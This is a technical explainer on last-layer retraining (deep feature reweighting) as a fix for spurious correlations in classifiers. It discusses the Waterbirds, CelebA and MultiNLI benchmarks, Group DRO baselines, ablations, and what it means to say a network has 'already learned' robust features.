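# Last-layer retraining on balanced data as evidence that robust features are already learned

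## Spurious features, worst-group accuracy and the three benchmarks

Last-layer retraining is a way to repair a neural network classifier that relies on a misleading cue, and it takes little compute. Researchers replace only the final linear layer and leave the rest of the trained network unchanged. They fit the new layer on a fairly small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. This works surprisingly well on standard tests, and its success has been used as evidence that the original network had already learned robust features.

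In the best-known example, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The classifier was right 98.1% of the time on average, but it did much worse when bird and background disagreed, as with a gull in front of a bamboo forest. On the worst combination of bird and background, it was right only 74.9% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised that figure to 92.9% by refitting only the final layer, which changed the weights on features the network already computed.

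This is puzzling because a linear layer has no access to the image, only to the outputs of earlier layers, which it combines in weighted sums. If new weights are enough to make the classifier rely on the bird, those outputs presumably already contained information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that such networks "still often learn core features" even when they rely on the background. How strongly the result supports that conclusion depends on what the accuracy figures measure, and on which data.

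### Features, groups and layers

In the bird task, the background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but not in every group. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A core feature, such as the bird's shape, determines the label in every group. Groups whose label and spurious feature seldom occur together in training are called minority groups. Waterbirds on land are the standard example.

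Ordinary training takes no account of groups. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the training set:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction on input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Every example has equal weight, so a group with 1% of the examples gets 1% of the total weight.

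The classifier has two parts. The feature extractor is every layer before the last one, and it turns an input $x$ into a vector $e(x)$, which has 2,048 entries in the image network that most of these experiments use. The last layer is linear and scores the classes by computing $We(x) + b$, where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the offsets. Last-layer retraining is any method that freezes $e$ and fits a new $W$ and $b$ on further data. Kirichenko and colleagues' version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses data in which every group is equally common.

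### How a high mean hides a poor worst group

Worst-group accuracy is test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the data. If group $g$ has share $p_g$ and accuracy $A_g$, then

$$\text{mean} = \sum_g p_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group} = \min_g A_g .$$

Waterbirds shows how far apart mean accuracy and worst-group accuracy can be. Its training set has 4,795 images, of which 4,555 show a bird on its usual background and 240 do not. With those proportions, a classifier that used only the background, predicting "waterbird" whenever there is water in the picture, would have a mean accuracy of 4,555/4,795, or 95.0%, and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Real classifiers are less extreme, but the smallest group counts for only 1.2% of the mean, so a shortfall of 25 points in that group lowers the mean by only 0.3 points.

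Average accuracies on Waterbirds are not always comparable between papers, because some papers weight the groups differently. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), who built the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in the test set to measure the rare groups with less noise. They then weighted each group's accuracy by the group's share of the skewed training set, and Kirichenko and colleagues did the same. The classifier that looks only at the background would score 95% with this weighting and 50% on a plain count of test images. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, instead report equal-group accuracy, which gives each group the same weight and would also be 50% for this classifier.

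The weighting also explains why correcting a classifier can lower its mean accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted their classifier, its mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, while its worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points. As long as the training proportions hold, the background helps predict the label, so a classifier that stops using it loses some accuracy on average.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

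Most of the evidence on last-layer retraining comes from three datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists them among the "widely adopted" benchmarks, and Holstege and colleagues still used the same three in September 2026. The group sizes below come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025).

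| Benchmark | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |
| CelebA | not blond, woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 |
| | not blond, man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 |
| | blond, woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 |
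| | blond, man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto separate pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird got the matching background. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so they have a much larger share of minority examples than the training set. Hill and colleagues note that the other two benchmarks have no such shift. They also note that some of the bird labels are known to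 be wrong, but they keep the standard labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues match the Waterbirds group sizes to the wrong groups. They list the four groups starting with waterbirds on water and give the sizes as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 "respectively", which would make waterbirds on water the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues, however, identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land. Those are 5% of all waterbirds, so there must be roughly 1,100 waterbirds in total, and the 1,057 are the ones on water. The 3,498 are landbirds on land. The 95% rule doesn't reveal the error, because both readings satisfy it, but the corrected order is consistent with Hill and colleagues' table, in which landbirds make up 76.8% of the training set.

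CelebA consists of ordinary photographs of celebrities. The task is to classify whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that 94% of the blond images show women. Gender predicts hair color well only for men. In the training set, 2% of men and a quarter of women are blond, so a classifier that used only gender would do best by always answering "not blond", which is correct for 85% of the images. Relying on gender most reduces accuracy on blond men, who make up about 1% of the data.

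Blond men are also scarce in the test set, which has only 180, so misclassifying one photograph lowers accuracy in that group by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues report standard deviations of 2.3 to 3.7 points for their CelebA worst-group accuracies, depending on the method. A gap of a point or two between methods on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

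MultiNLI is a text benchmark in which a classifier reads a premise and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The spurious feature is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis, which is correlated with the contradiction label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced this link to how the hypotheses were written. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Gururangan and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label.

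Negation is a weaker cue than background is in Waterbirds. About 7% of the training examples contain one of the four negation words, and 76% of those are contradictions, whereas 98% of the Waterbirds training images with a land background show landbirds. The two rarest groups are entailment with negation (1,521 examples) and neutral with negation (1,992). *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on the neutral group, even though it is the larger of the two, so rarity alone does not explain which group is hardest.

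It is also debatable whether negation is spurious in the way a pasted background is. A classifier that ignored the word "no" could hardly tell that "there is no clash about art" contradicts a premise about such a clash. Holstege and colleagues similarly suggest that negation words may be necessary for the task. The core feature in MultiNLI is something like the relation between two sentences, and negation is part of that relation. A poor result on MultiNLI is therefore harder to interpret than one on Waterbirds, where bird and background come from different photographs.

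Each of the three benchmarks poses one narrow task with groups that researchers knew in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes this kind of test in general for that limitation. How informative worst-group accuracy is depends on the choice of groups. A classifier could do well on all four Waterbirds groups and still depend on another cue that nobody labeled.

### Group DRO and the usual base models

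A refitted last layer needs a yardstick: how well would the whole network do if training had aimed at the worst group from the start? The usual answer is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues developed for large neural networks. It replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

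Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $\hat{P}_g$ is the training data of group $g$. The maximum selects the group with the highest expected loss, and the minimum is over the parameters of every layer. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. This requires a group label for every training example, which later methods such as *Just Train Twice* were designed to avoid. Because Group DRO uses all these labels and adjusts the whole network, researchers often treat it as an oracle or an upper bound, as Izmailov and colleagues observe. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses it as the baseline with full group labels.

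Group DRO is an "upper bound" only by convention. It minimizes the worst group's training loss, and a large network can fit its training set almost perfectly. Once the loss is near zero in every group, the average and the maximum are both near zero, and the two objectives no longer conflict. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, where ERM and Group DRO both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy under ordinary settings. Group DRO did far better only when they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the stronger penalty it reached 86.7%, against 37.8% for ERM. A fair comparison with full robust training therefore needs a carefully regularized Group DRO run, because a weak one would make other methods look better by comparison.

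Researchers nearly always use the same networks. For Waterbirds and CelebA they use ResNet-50, a convolutional image network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection. For MultiNLI they use BERT, a language model pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. They then continue training all the layers on the benchmark, with ERM or with Group DRO. Both networks date from the 2010s, and continuing to use them has kept results roughly comparable over the years but left larger models mostly to separate experiments. Because both are pretrained, the ERM feature extractor used for refitting had already learned from a great many photographs or sentences before it was trained on the benchmark.

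## How the last layer is refitted on balanced data

In deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new last layer by logistic regression, using a few hundred to a few thousand examples on the main benchmarks. Since the feature extractor is frozen, each example needs to pass through it only once. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), the hypothesis behind the method is that ERM networks fail on minority groups because the last layer gives the spurious features too much weight.

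### The algorithm

The version that reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds has seven steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, imbalanced training set, without weighting any group or class. On Waterbirds this took 100 passes over the data, with no early stopping.
2. Discard the last layer. Run the validation and test examples through the feature extractor and save the vectors $e(x)$.
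3. Build a balanced reweighting set from the validation data, which has group labels. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Standardize the features by subtracting each one's mean over the reweighting data and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the standardized features.
6. Choose the strength of the penalty by fitting on one half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half.
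7. With that strength fixed, refit on the whole validation set ten times, each time with a new random balanced subset, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, the new layer needs only one weight vector $w$ and one offset $b$, and the sign of the score $w^\top z + b$ gives the prediction. (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) gives the original network a single output too, which makes the old and new weights comparable feature by feature.) Let $z_i$ be the standardized feature vector of example $i$, let $y_i$ be its label, either $+1$ or $-1$, and let $B$ be a balanced subset. Each fit then solves

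$$(\hat w, \hat b) = \arg\min_{w,\,b}\; \|w\|_1 \;+\; C \sum_{i \in B} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top z_i + b)}\right).$$

The first term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The second is the logistic loss, which is large when the score has the wrong sign. A smaller constant $C$ makes the penalty stronger relative to the loss. Izmailov and colleagues, who used the same implementation, list seven values of $C$ to try, from 1 down to 0.01. Standardizing the features matters because the penalty applies equally to all weights. Without standardization, a feature with a small numerical range would need a larger weight, and so incur a larger penalty, than an equally informative feature with a wide range.

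$C$ is the only setting to tune in the second stage, but on Waterbirds the choice depends on very few images. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, so each half has about 66 per background, and one more mistake in either group lowers that group's accuracy by 1.5 points.

The balanced subsets are also small. A Waterbirds subset has 532 images, with 133 from each of four groups. A CelebA subset has 728 images, with 182 from each of four groups, and leaves out 96% of the validation photographs. A MultiNLI subset has 3,678 sentence pairs, with 613 from each of six groups.

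Unlike Group DRO, DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all competing methods, including those that train without group labels, already use group-labeled validation data to choose their settings. They advise anyone who has such data to also use it to fit part of the model.

### A toy case with two features

Suppose the feature extractor outputs two numbers, a core feature and a spurious feature, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label always equals the core feature. Let the trained last layer have weights $(1, 2)$ and no offset, so the spurious feature counts twice as much as the core feature.

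| Features (core, spurious) | Label | Group | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | majority | 3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | minority | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | minority | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | majority | −3 | −1 |

With weights $(1, 2)$, the positive minority example $(1, -1)$ scores $1 - 2 = -1$, so the classifier gets it wrong. It also gets the other minority group wrong, but it gets both majority groups right. With the refitted weights $(1, 0)$, the same example scores 1 and the classifier gets all four groups right, although the feature values haven't changed.

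Logistic regression arrives at a spurious weight of zero because of the balance of the data. Call the core weight $a$ and the spurious weight $s$. Multiplying score by label gives $a + s$ for every majority example and $a - s$ for every minority example. If a share $p$ of the data comes from the majority groups, the average loss is

$$L(a, s) = p\,\ell(a + s) + (1 - p)\,\ell(a - s), \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

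At $s = 0$, the slope of this loss with respect to $s$ is $(2p - 1)\,\ell'(a)$. The derivative $\ell'$ is always negative, so when $p$ is above one half, the loss falls as $s$ rises above zero. Some reliance on the spurious feature therefore lowers the loss on imbalanced data. When $p$ is one half, the slope is zero, and since $\ell$ is convex, $s = 0$ minimizes the loss. The L1 penalty further raises the objective for any nonzero $s$. The size of the core weight depends on $C$, but any positive weight gives the same predictions as a weight of 1.

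The starting weights $(1, 2)$ are an assumption. If both features were this clean, ERM would give the core feature at least as much weight as the spurious one, because the core feature is right on every example. In a real network the core feature is noisier, and the network can also memorize rare examples. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) notes that networks reach zero training error on Waterbirds but still do badly on new minority images, which implies that they have memorized the minority images in the training set.

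The toy case's assumption that scores add is fairly realistic for Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a trained network on the test birds against plain grey and, separately, on the test backgrounds without birds. The two scores added up to roughly the score for the combined picture.

Refitting adds no new features. Suppose the extractor output only the spurious number. The examples $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ would both reach the last layer as $-1$, and any choice of weights would give them the same score. One of the two groups would have zero accuracy, however well balanced the reweighting set was. The last layer also cannot use information that earlier layers compute and later layers drop. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) tries to recover such information by fitting the linear layer on features from the intermediate layers too, although most of the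 features its procedure selected came from deep in the network.

Since the extractor stays fixed, a refit can also measure what the extractor has learned. Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, used DFR to do this for networks that classify graphs. After ten passes over the training data, a refit on the frozen features reached 87.5% accuracy on test graphs from a shifted distribution. The accuracy of the network's own last layer rose slowly over training, from 35.4% to 73.0%. But a refit on an encoder trained only to reconstruct graphs, without any labels, reached 90.7%, also after ten passes. A high score after refitting therefore does not show that the labels helped teach the network the feature.

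### What each design choice contributes

Group balance matters most in the refit. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1, both in the ERM training set and in the held-out set for the refit, keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. Refitting at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness*, had already concluded from a range of post-hoc corrections that the distribution of the validation data was "paramount".

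DFR's rule of equal groups is a sensible default, but it is not always optimal. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Their explanation is that the best mix for this benchmark has more majority than minority examples.

#### The penalty and the averaging

The L1 penalty is there because the reweighting set is small. For Waterbirds, each subset has about 500 images, and each image has 2,048 features. With more features than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, but many of the classifiers that do so rely on coincidences in those images. The penalty sets most weights to zero, which leaves fewer coincidences for the classifier to rely on. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

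Even so, most of the improvement over ERM remains without the penalty, since ERM reached only 74.9% and 46.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the penalty when they had more data. They used an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, in experiments with tens of thousands of ImageNet pictures, and no penalty with 1.2 million.

Averaging reduces a different source of noise, the random choice of which majority examples to keep. Because the model is linear, the averaged weights give exactly the average of the ten scores, as long as all ten fits standardize the features in the same way. On CelebA, a single fit had a worst-group accuracy of 85%, and the average of three had 88.6%. Further fits added little. The effect was smaller on Waterbirds, probably because its subsets overlap more. One CelebA subset includes 182 of the 8,535 non-blond women in the validation set, or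 2%, so two subsets share hardly any of them. One Waterbirds subset includes 28% of the landbirds on land.

Averaging does not reduce noise in the smallest group, because every subset contains the same 182 blond men. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the test set has only 180 blond men and 3.6 points is a difference of six or seven photographs.

#### Held-out data

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried drawing DFR's balanced subset from the training set, which leaves the validation data free for tuning, but this worked less well on all three benchmarks than drawing it from the validation data. They also trained a second set of networks with the minority groups removed from the ERM stage, then refitted the last layer on balanced training data that included those groups. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

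| Feature extractor | Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all groups | original | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| ERM on all groups | refitted on reused training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 |
| ERM on all groups | refitted on held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| ERM without minority groups | original | 31.9 | 21.7 | 66.0 |
| ERM without minority groups | refitted on training data with minority groups | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 |

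The likely cause is a shift in the features of the minority groups. For example, during ERM the network adjusts all its layers until it correctly classifies the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, partly by memorizing them, so their feature vectors differ from those of new waterbirds on land. A last layer fitted on these vectors learns to separate points whose positions in feature space differ from those of the test points. If the feature extractor has never been trained on the refitting examples, their features have the same distribution as those of test examples from the same group, so the boundary also works on test examples.

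Two sets of plots support this account. Kirichenko and colleagues projected the 2,048 features onto their two main directions of variation. The minority groups in the reweighting and test sets overlapped when the reweighting data was held out, but moved apart when it was reused. Nguyen and colleagues also plotted Waterbirds features in two dimensions and found that the minority groups were better separated from the majority groups in unseen images than in training images. Reducing 2,048 dimensions to two can mislead, so neither set of plots is strong evidence by itself.

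The accuracies are better evidence, especially on CelebA. The training set has 1,387 blond men, so a balanced subset of it has 5,548 photographs, more than seven times as many as the 728 from the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues also tuned class weights for the reused training data but not for the validation data. Accuracy was still 7.6 points lower with the reused data. The Waterbirds comparison is less conclusive because the reused set is also smaller, with 224 images against 532.

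The networks trained without minority groups test the explanation more directly, because the minority examples, though drawn from the training set, are new to them when the last layer is refitted. On CelebA, refitting such a network gave 89.0%, compared with 80.7% for the network that had trained on the blond men and then reused them. On MultiNLI the gain was 1.5 points. Kirichenko and colleagues write that this variant beat reused data on every dataset, but on Waterbirds they report 89.9% for the variant and 90.2% for reused data, a difference well within the noise.

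Hill and colleagues looked for a more general benefit of held-out data and did not find one. They suspected neural collapse, in which each class's feature vectors shrink toward the class average late in training. This would distort the features of training examples but not those of held-out examples. They saw no clear sign of collapse, even after more than three times the usual length of training, and the spread of features within classes was similar on training and held-out data. However, their measure covers whole classes, in which minority examples count for little, so it could miss a shift confined to the minority groups.

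#### The ERM stage

DFR is fairly insensitive to how the ERM stage is run. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of learning rate, regularization, batch size and data augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before refitting and from 88.0% to 93.1% after. The network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%, so worst-group accuracy with the original last layer is a poor guide to accuracy after refitting.

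Accuracy can be much lower with other feature extractors. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares several last-layer fits on features from a deliberately simple training setup. Group DRO applied to the last layer alone reached 65.4% on Waterbirds and 75.7% on CelebA, against published figures of 91.4% and 88.9% for the full method. The paper warns that these figures are not directly comparable, because it also measures accuracy on a different, pooled evaluation set. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the features, but the gap is a reason not to assume that refitting will reach 90% on any given network.

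### Earlier and parallel versions

Refitting a last layer on rebalanced data was an established technique before 2022. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) used it in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* for datasets in which a few classes have many examples and most have few. One of their benchmarks has between 5 and 1,280 images per class. The usual remedy was to rebalance the classes while training the whole network. Kang and colleagues instead separated learning the features from fitting the last layer, and found that the best features came from ordinary sampling, which picks every image with equal probability. They then froze the features, reset the last layer and trained it for ten more passes with class-balanced sampling, which first picks a class at random and then an image from that class.

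They also tried a correction that takes less compute. It keeps the direction of each class's weight vector fixed and learns only one scaling factor per class. This makes sense for rare classes, whose weight vectors tend to be too short.

Classifier retraining remains a standard baseline in long-tailed recognition. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that retraining recovers accuracy on rare classes even when the first stage used a loss that accounts for class frequencies.

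Balancing the classes does little about a spurious feature, however. If half the images in a batch are waterbirds and half are landbirds, 95% of each are still on their usual background, so the background predicts the label just as well as before. Class balancing would change nothing on MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced. Scaling factors are even less suited to the problem, since rescaling $(1, 2)$ in the toy case by any positive number changes no prediction.

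Kirichenko and colleagues ran both of Kang and colleagues' methods, and some intermediate versions, on Waterbirds and CelebA. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Refit | Data | Balancing | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | – | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| One scaling factor per class | training | class-balanced sampling | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Whole last layer | training | class-balanced sampling | 74.5 | 52.9 |
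| Whole last layer | training | group-balanced sampling | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Whole last layer | validation | group-balanced sampling | 89.2 | 67.7 |
| DFR | training | group subsampling | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| DFR | validation | group subsampling | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that subsampling, which discards majority examples, works better than balanced sampling, which keeps them all and draws the rare ones more often. The two DFR rows also differ from the rest in the penalty, the averaging and the fitting procedure, so the table alone doesn't establish this. On Waterbirds, the penalty could account for the whole difference on validation data, because DFR without it reached 87.7%, slightly less than the 89.2% for balanced sampling. The case for subsampling is much stronger on CelebA, where DFR reached 86.0% without the penalty and 85% with a single subset, both far above the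 67.7% for balanced sampling.

Repetition is also likely to do the most harm on CelebA. Balanced sampling from its validation set draws each blond man about 47 times as often as each non-blond woman. A linear classifier with 2,048 features can fit the 182 heavily repeated photographs through coincidences, and training then does little to change how it classifies blond men in general. The corresponding ratio for the Waterbirds validation set is only 3.5 to 1. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) starts from a similar failure, in which giving minority examples more weight does not help when the whole network is trained and can reach zero training error.

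By 2021, *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, by Menon, Rawat and Kumar, had extended the idea from rare classes to rare groups. Their procedure, which is very close to DFR, trains with ERM, freezes the features, and retrains the classifier with the dominant groups subsampled. They concluded that the bias of overparameterised networks can be confined to the classification layer. They also proposed keeping the weights fixed and using a different decision threshold for each value of the spurious feature. In the toy case, a threshold of 2 when the spurious feature is $+1$ and $-2$ when it is $-1$ would correct every error. Unlike a refit, this method requires knowing the spurious feature of each test example.

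Menon and colleagues' retraining differs from DFR mainly in refitting the last layer on training data instead of held-out data. Going by the comparison of reused and held-out data, this lowers worst-group accuracy by 2.7 points on Waterbirds, 7.6 on CelebA and 3.2 on MultiNLI.

Nguyen and colleagues developed their method at the same time as DFR and also required that the last layer be fitted on data not used to train the features. They divide the training set in two, train the feature extractor with ERM on one part, and fit the last layer with Group DRO on the other, which needs group labels. Restricting Group DRO to a single linear layer gives it less capacity to overfit small groups. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that memorization explains an odd result in Kang and colleagues' earlier work on rare classes, where rescaling the old weights worked better than retraining them. Kang and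 colleagues had retrained the weights on the same images used to train the features.

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) applied last-layer refitting to domain generalization, where a network is trained on several kinds of data and tested on a new kind. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the available domains, froze it, and fitted a new linear layer on data from all domains, including the target. They call this "cheating" because domain generalization allows no target data in training, though they did keep the test examples out of the fit. Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a whole network trained on all domains, but about 5 points lower on a few of them.

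Rosenfeld and colleagues used the refit as a diagnostic, and the method they later proposed uses no labels from the target domain. Their refit involved no groups or balancing. Its gain came from giving the last layer examples from the new domain, whereas DFR's gain comes from changing the mix of groups already in the training set. Much like Kirichenko and colleagues, they interpret their result as evidence that ERM features are often good enough and that the weak point is the classifier on top. They also caution that features sufficient for a linear classifier need not correspond to anything meaningful, such as the shape of a bird, and this caution applies to DFR as well.

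## What it means to say a feature is already learned

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded from the success of last-layer retraining that ERM networks learn core features, and later papers often start from that conclusion. Hill and colleagues, for example, write that last-layer retraining works only if ERM has learned both core and spurious features. But "learned" can mean several things, and successful retraining is evidence for only some of them.

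### Four meanings of "learned"

Someone who says that a network has learned the shape of a bird could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What it means for the bird | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The feature vector carries information about the bird | Try decoders of any complexity on new images |
| Linear decodability | Some weighted sum of the features separates waterbirds from landbirds in every group | Refit the last layer on balanced data |
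| Origin | Training on the benchmark produced the features that carry this information | Refit the same extractor as it was before that training |
| Use | The original classifier's output depends on the bird | Change the picture and leave the weights alone |

Saying that a feature is present is a very weak claim. A photograph's pixels already carry all the information it has about the bird, so an extractor that discarded nothing would also have the feature. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review covering philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes carrying information, being useful, having a usable format and actually being in use. One of its examples is the retina, whose output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs much more processing before a linear decoder could read it. The opposite case is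 a rat whose brain encodes the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form that has no bearing on finding food. The review's list leaves out where a feature came from, which matters here because "already learned" suggests that the extractor acquired it through training.

Linear decodability has an exact definition. For a frozen extractor $e$ and two classes $y = \pm 1$, let

$$A(w, b) = \min_{g}\; \Pr\big[\,y\,(w^\top e(x) + b) > 0 \;\big|\; g\,\big]$$

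be the worst-group accuracy of a last layer with weights $w$ and offset $b$. The core feature is linearly decodable if some choice of $w$ and $b$ makes $A$ high. ERM's own choice may be a poor one. A refit tries one alternative, so its accuracy is an estimate of what is at least possible with those features. Izmailov and colleagues use this as their measure of feature quality.

### From a successful refit to "already learned"

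Written out in steps, the usual inference is:

1. An ERM network has low accuracy on minority groups.
2. A new last layer, fitted to the network's frozen features on balanced data, has high accuracy on new examples from those groups.
3. A linear layer cannot create features. It can only reweight the ones it receives.
4. So the core features were already there, and the old last layer weighted them badly.

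Low accuracy on minority groups is ambiguous evidence about use, because we can't tell from the errors alone whether the core feature has no influence or the spurious feature outweighs it. In the toy case with two features, the weights $(0, 1)$, which ignore the core feature, make the same predictions as $(1, 2)$, which give it some weight. On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy of 74.9% is well above the zero that a background-only classifier would score, which suggests that the bird had some influence.

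The success of the refit is evidence that the features are linearly decodable, and therefore present. A failure would not have shown that they were absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a structure can be present even when a linear probe cannot recover it. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly notes that if masking a trained network's inputs fails to restore good predictions, a different readout might still recover the information.

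That a linear layer creates no features is the reason for crediting the frozen extractor with the result. For any fixed $w$ and $b$,

$$I\big(y;\, w^\top e(x) + b\big) \;\le\; I\big(y;\, e(x)\big) \;\le\; I\big(y;\, x\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the new score predicts the labels of new images, the feature vector must carry at least that much information about them. The extractor, in turn, cannot add information that the image lacks, but it can put the information into a form that a linear layer can read.

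However, "feature" has two meanings in this step. If features are the individual numbers in the vector, the premise is true, because a refit cannot add to the 2,048 numbers already there. But the conclusion is then only that a linear layer can identify the bird from these numbers together. If a feature is something like a bird detector, the refit may have assembled it for the first time, because it can compute a weighted sum that no part of the original network computed.

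The same features give a much higher worst-group accuracy with different last-layer weights, so the old weights were bad almost by definition. This does not show that training produced the features. Pretraining could have supplied them, and the argument has no premise about the extractor before training. Nor does it show that the original model used the features, because the refit throws away the layer whose behavior is in question. To test for use, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

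### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues ran such a test by training pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background matched 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. For the 100% version, they deleted every minority image. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature, and tested those networks on backgrounds without birds. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent.

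| Training images | Classify bird: ordinary images | Classify bird: grey background | Classify background: ordinary images | Classify background: no bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| 95% match | 73.8 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 93.1 |
| 100% match | 38.4 | 94.0 | 36.1 | 92.7 |
| Only the part that determines the label | 75.2 | 95.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 |

With the backgrounds greyed out, the networks trained at 95% and 100% were almost as accurate as the network trained on birds alone. The original last layer, with no refitting, produced both the 38.4% and the 94%, so its output must depend on the bird. The grey-background test is therefore better evidence than any refit that these networks used the bird features, and it shows that they gave the background more weight.

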